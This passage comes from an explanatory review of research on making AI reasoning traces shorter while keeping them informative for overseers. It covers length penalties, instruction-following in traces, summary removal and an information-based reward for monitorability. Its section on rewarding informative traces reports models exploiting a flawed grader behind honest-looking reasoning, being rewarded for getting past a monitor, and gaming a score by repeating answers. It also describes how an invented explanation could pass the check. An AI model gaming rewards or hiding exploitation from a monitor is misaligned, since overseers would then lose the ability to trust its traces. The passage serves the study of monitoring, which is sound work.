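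NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. It doesn't say how much of that drop was in the private reasoning and how much was in the visible answer, though its training recipe is one of the few that score the two separately.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, describe something closer to a penalty on the reasoning alone. Their judges never read the reasoning, and an appendix describes a penalty for reasoning tokens beyond 6,144 per turn. But they compare each trained model with the original, so any change in answer length could come from the penalty or from the rest of the training. Testing whether the penalty affects answer length would require two training runs that differ only in the penalty.

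### Training the trace to follow instructions

Developers can also train a model to obey requests about its reasoning, so that the user decides when the trace should be short. Kwon and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b, using the same types of rule as in their ReasonIF benchmark. They collected the model's traces, rewrote them to follow the rules, and fine-tuned the model on the results. Simple programs applied the rules about capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, while GPT-4o rewrote traces to change the language or meet a word limit.

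After training on 238 examples, overall compliance in the trace rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Word limits were the only type of rule for which compliance got worse. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 0.38 for word limits, above its starting level, and 0.44 overall. But accuracy fell to 0.68, or about 27 more wrong answers on the benchmark's 300 questions than before training. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training prompts were very different from the test questions.

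The training examples may explain some of the trouble with word limits. Even after rewriting, only 72% of the word-limit examples met their limit, compared with at least 93% for every other type of rule. The researchers also truncated these traces after GPT-4o rewrote them. A model trained on truncated text may learn to stop in the middle of its reasoning rather than reason more concisely, which could lower its accuracy. The reported scores measure accuracy and whether the trace complied, so they don't show whether the visible answer changed length.

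Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment that did check the answer. They fine-tuned six models to follow instructions about the format, style or type of their reasoning, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that software can load and remove quickly. In one version, the model used a single adapter, trained on trace instructions, for the whole response. In another, the software switched to a different adapter when the trace ended. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with compliance measured on a general instruction-following benchmark and accuracy on mathematics problems.

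| | Compliance in trace | Compliance in answer | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 87% | 41% |
| One adapter, trained on trace instructions | 76% | 47% | 17% |
| Separate adapters for trace and answer | 76% | 86% | 23% |

Training on trace instructions made the model much worse at following instructions in its answers. Switching adapters for the answers fixed this almost completely, even though the traces still came from the same adapter. The damage must therefore have come mostly from the weights, not from the content of the traces. This supports the shared-weights explanation of spillover, in this case from the trace to the answer.

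The evidence is limited because the training examples included answers as well as traces, so they did not train the trace alone, and none of the instructions concerned length. The switch also worked less well for the larger Phi 4 model, whose compliance in the answer fell from 92% to 49% and recovered only to 66%. Separate adapters restored little of the lost mathematics accuracy. Puerto and colleagues see this as a general trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions while reasoning, but acknowledge that their small training set may have contributed.

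### Choosing what to cut

The methods so far control length or style without considering which text an overseer needs. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, removes a specific passage, the summary that a model typically writes between its reasoning and the final result. The researchers deleted this summary from a set of responses and fine-tuned models on the rest. The summary usually comes after the marker that ends the reasoning, so it belongs to the visible answer, although the researchers describe it as part of the trace.

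The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,295 | 69.9% |
| Summary removed | 7,475 | 70.1% |
| Summary removed, then a length penalty | 5,918 | 68.7% |

Removing the summary cut token use by 10% without reducing accuracy. The researchers conclude that the summary doesn't contribute to performance, because the model has already found the answer by then. That is true if performance means accuracy, but the summary can still matter to a reader, who may have no other explanation.

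This first stage provides only one of the three things an overseer might want, an unaltered full trace. It does not trim redundant reasoning, and people who see only the answer get a bare result, much like the single-letter answers that hid the influence of hints in Young's tests.

The length penalty in the next stage does shorten the reasoning. For a correct response, it equals the share of tokens that come after the first appearance of the correct answer. Suppose a model first states the correct answer 3,000 tokens into a 4,000-token trace, then writes a visible answer of 500 tokens. The penalty is 1,500 / 4,500, or 0.33. Stopping the trace at 3,000 tokens would lower it to 500 / 3,500, or 0.14. If a model starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it, the text before the correction isn't penalized, so the penalty doesn't discourage useful checking.

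But as written, the formula also penalizes everything in the visible answer, including caveats. It counts all later reasoning as waste, even an admission that a note in the prompt gave away the answer. The text that the method trims is therefore redundant only in the sense that the model doesn't need it.

### Rewarding informative traces

A method from February 2026 starts from what the trace tells a reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and each attempt gets a score:

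score = log p(output | its own trace) − log(average p(output | each of the 16 traces))

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across all 16 traces, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the score is 0. The researchers divide the score by the output's length so that longer outputs don't get larger rewards, and they cap the reward.

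The researchers tested this on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the grading. On one set of mathematics problems, any negative number counted as correct. A model trained only for reward learned to write traces that looked like honest working, then give an answer that exploited the flaw. This happened without any pressure on the trace, and it also happened on a task translating mathematics into a formal language. The problem got worse when the researchers rewarded the model for getting past a monitor. Adding the information score kept the monitor accurate and stopped the exploitation on the mathematics problems. It also stopped exploitation on a coding task, but only reduced it on the translation task.

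Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models that lack the long, separately trained traces of current reasoning models. Anwar and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to test whether a model would game the score. When told in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model wrote its answer at least twice in 55% of traces, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. Repeating the answer earned little extra reward, and a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces.

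This method is the best one here for a monitor that reads the whole trace. It doesn't help people who see only the answer, because a bare result can score as well as a full explanation. It also doesn't shorten the trace, because the score doesn't penalize trace length. A developer could add a length penalty and keep the information score to guard against cutting too much.

That safeguard could miss a made-up explanation. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose option C. A trace that includes the hint's influence makes C predictable, but so does a trace with an invented medical argument for C, and both could earn the same score. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers properties of the output and may not extend to properties of the process that produced it.

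They also tested a version that addresses this more directly by giving the model +1 when a monitor reading the trace reaches the right verdict and −1 when it doesn't. The developer has to know the right verdict during training, which is rarely possible for real misbehaviour. The hint test could supply that verdict, but only in artificial cases.
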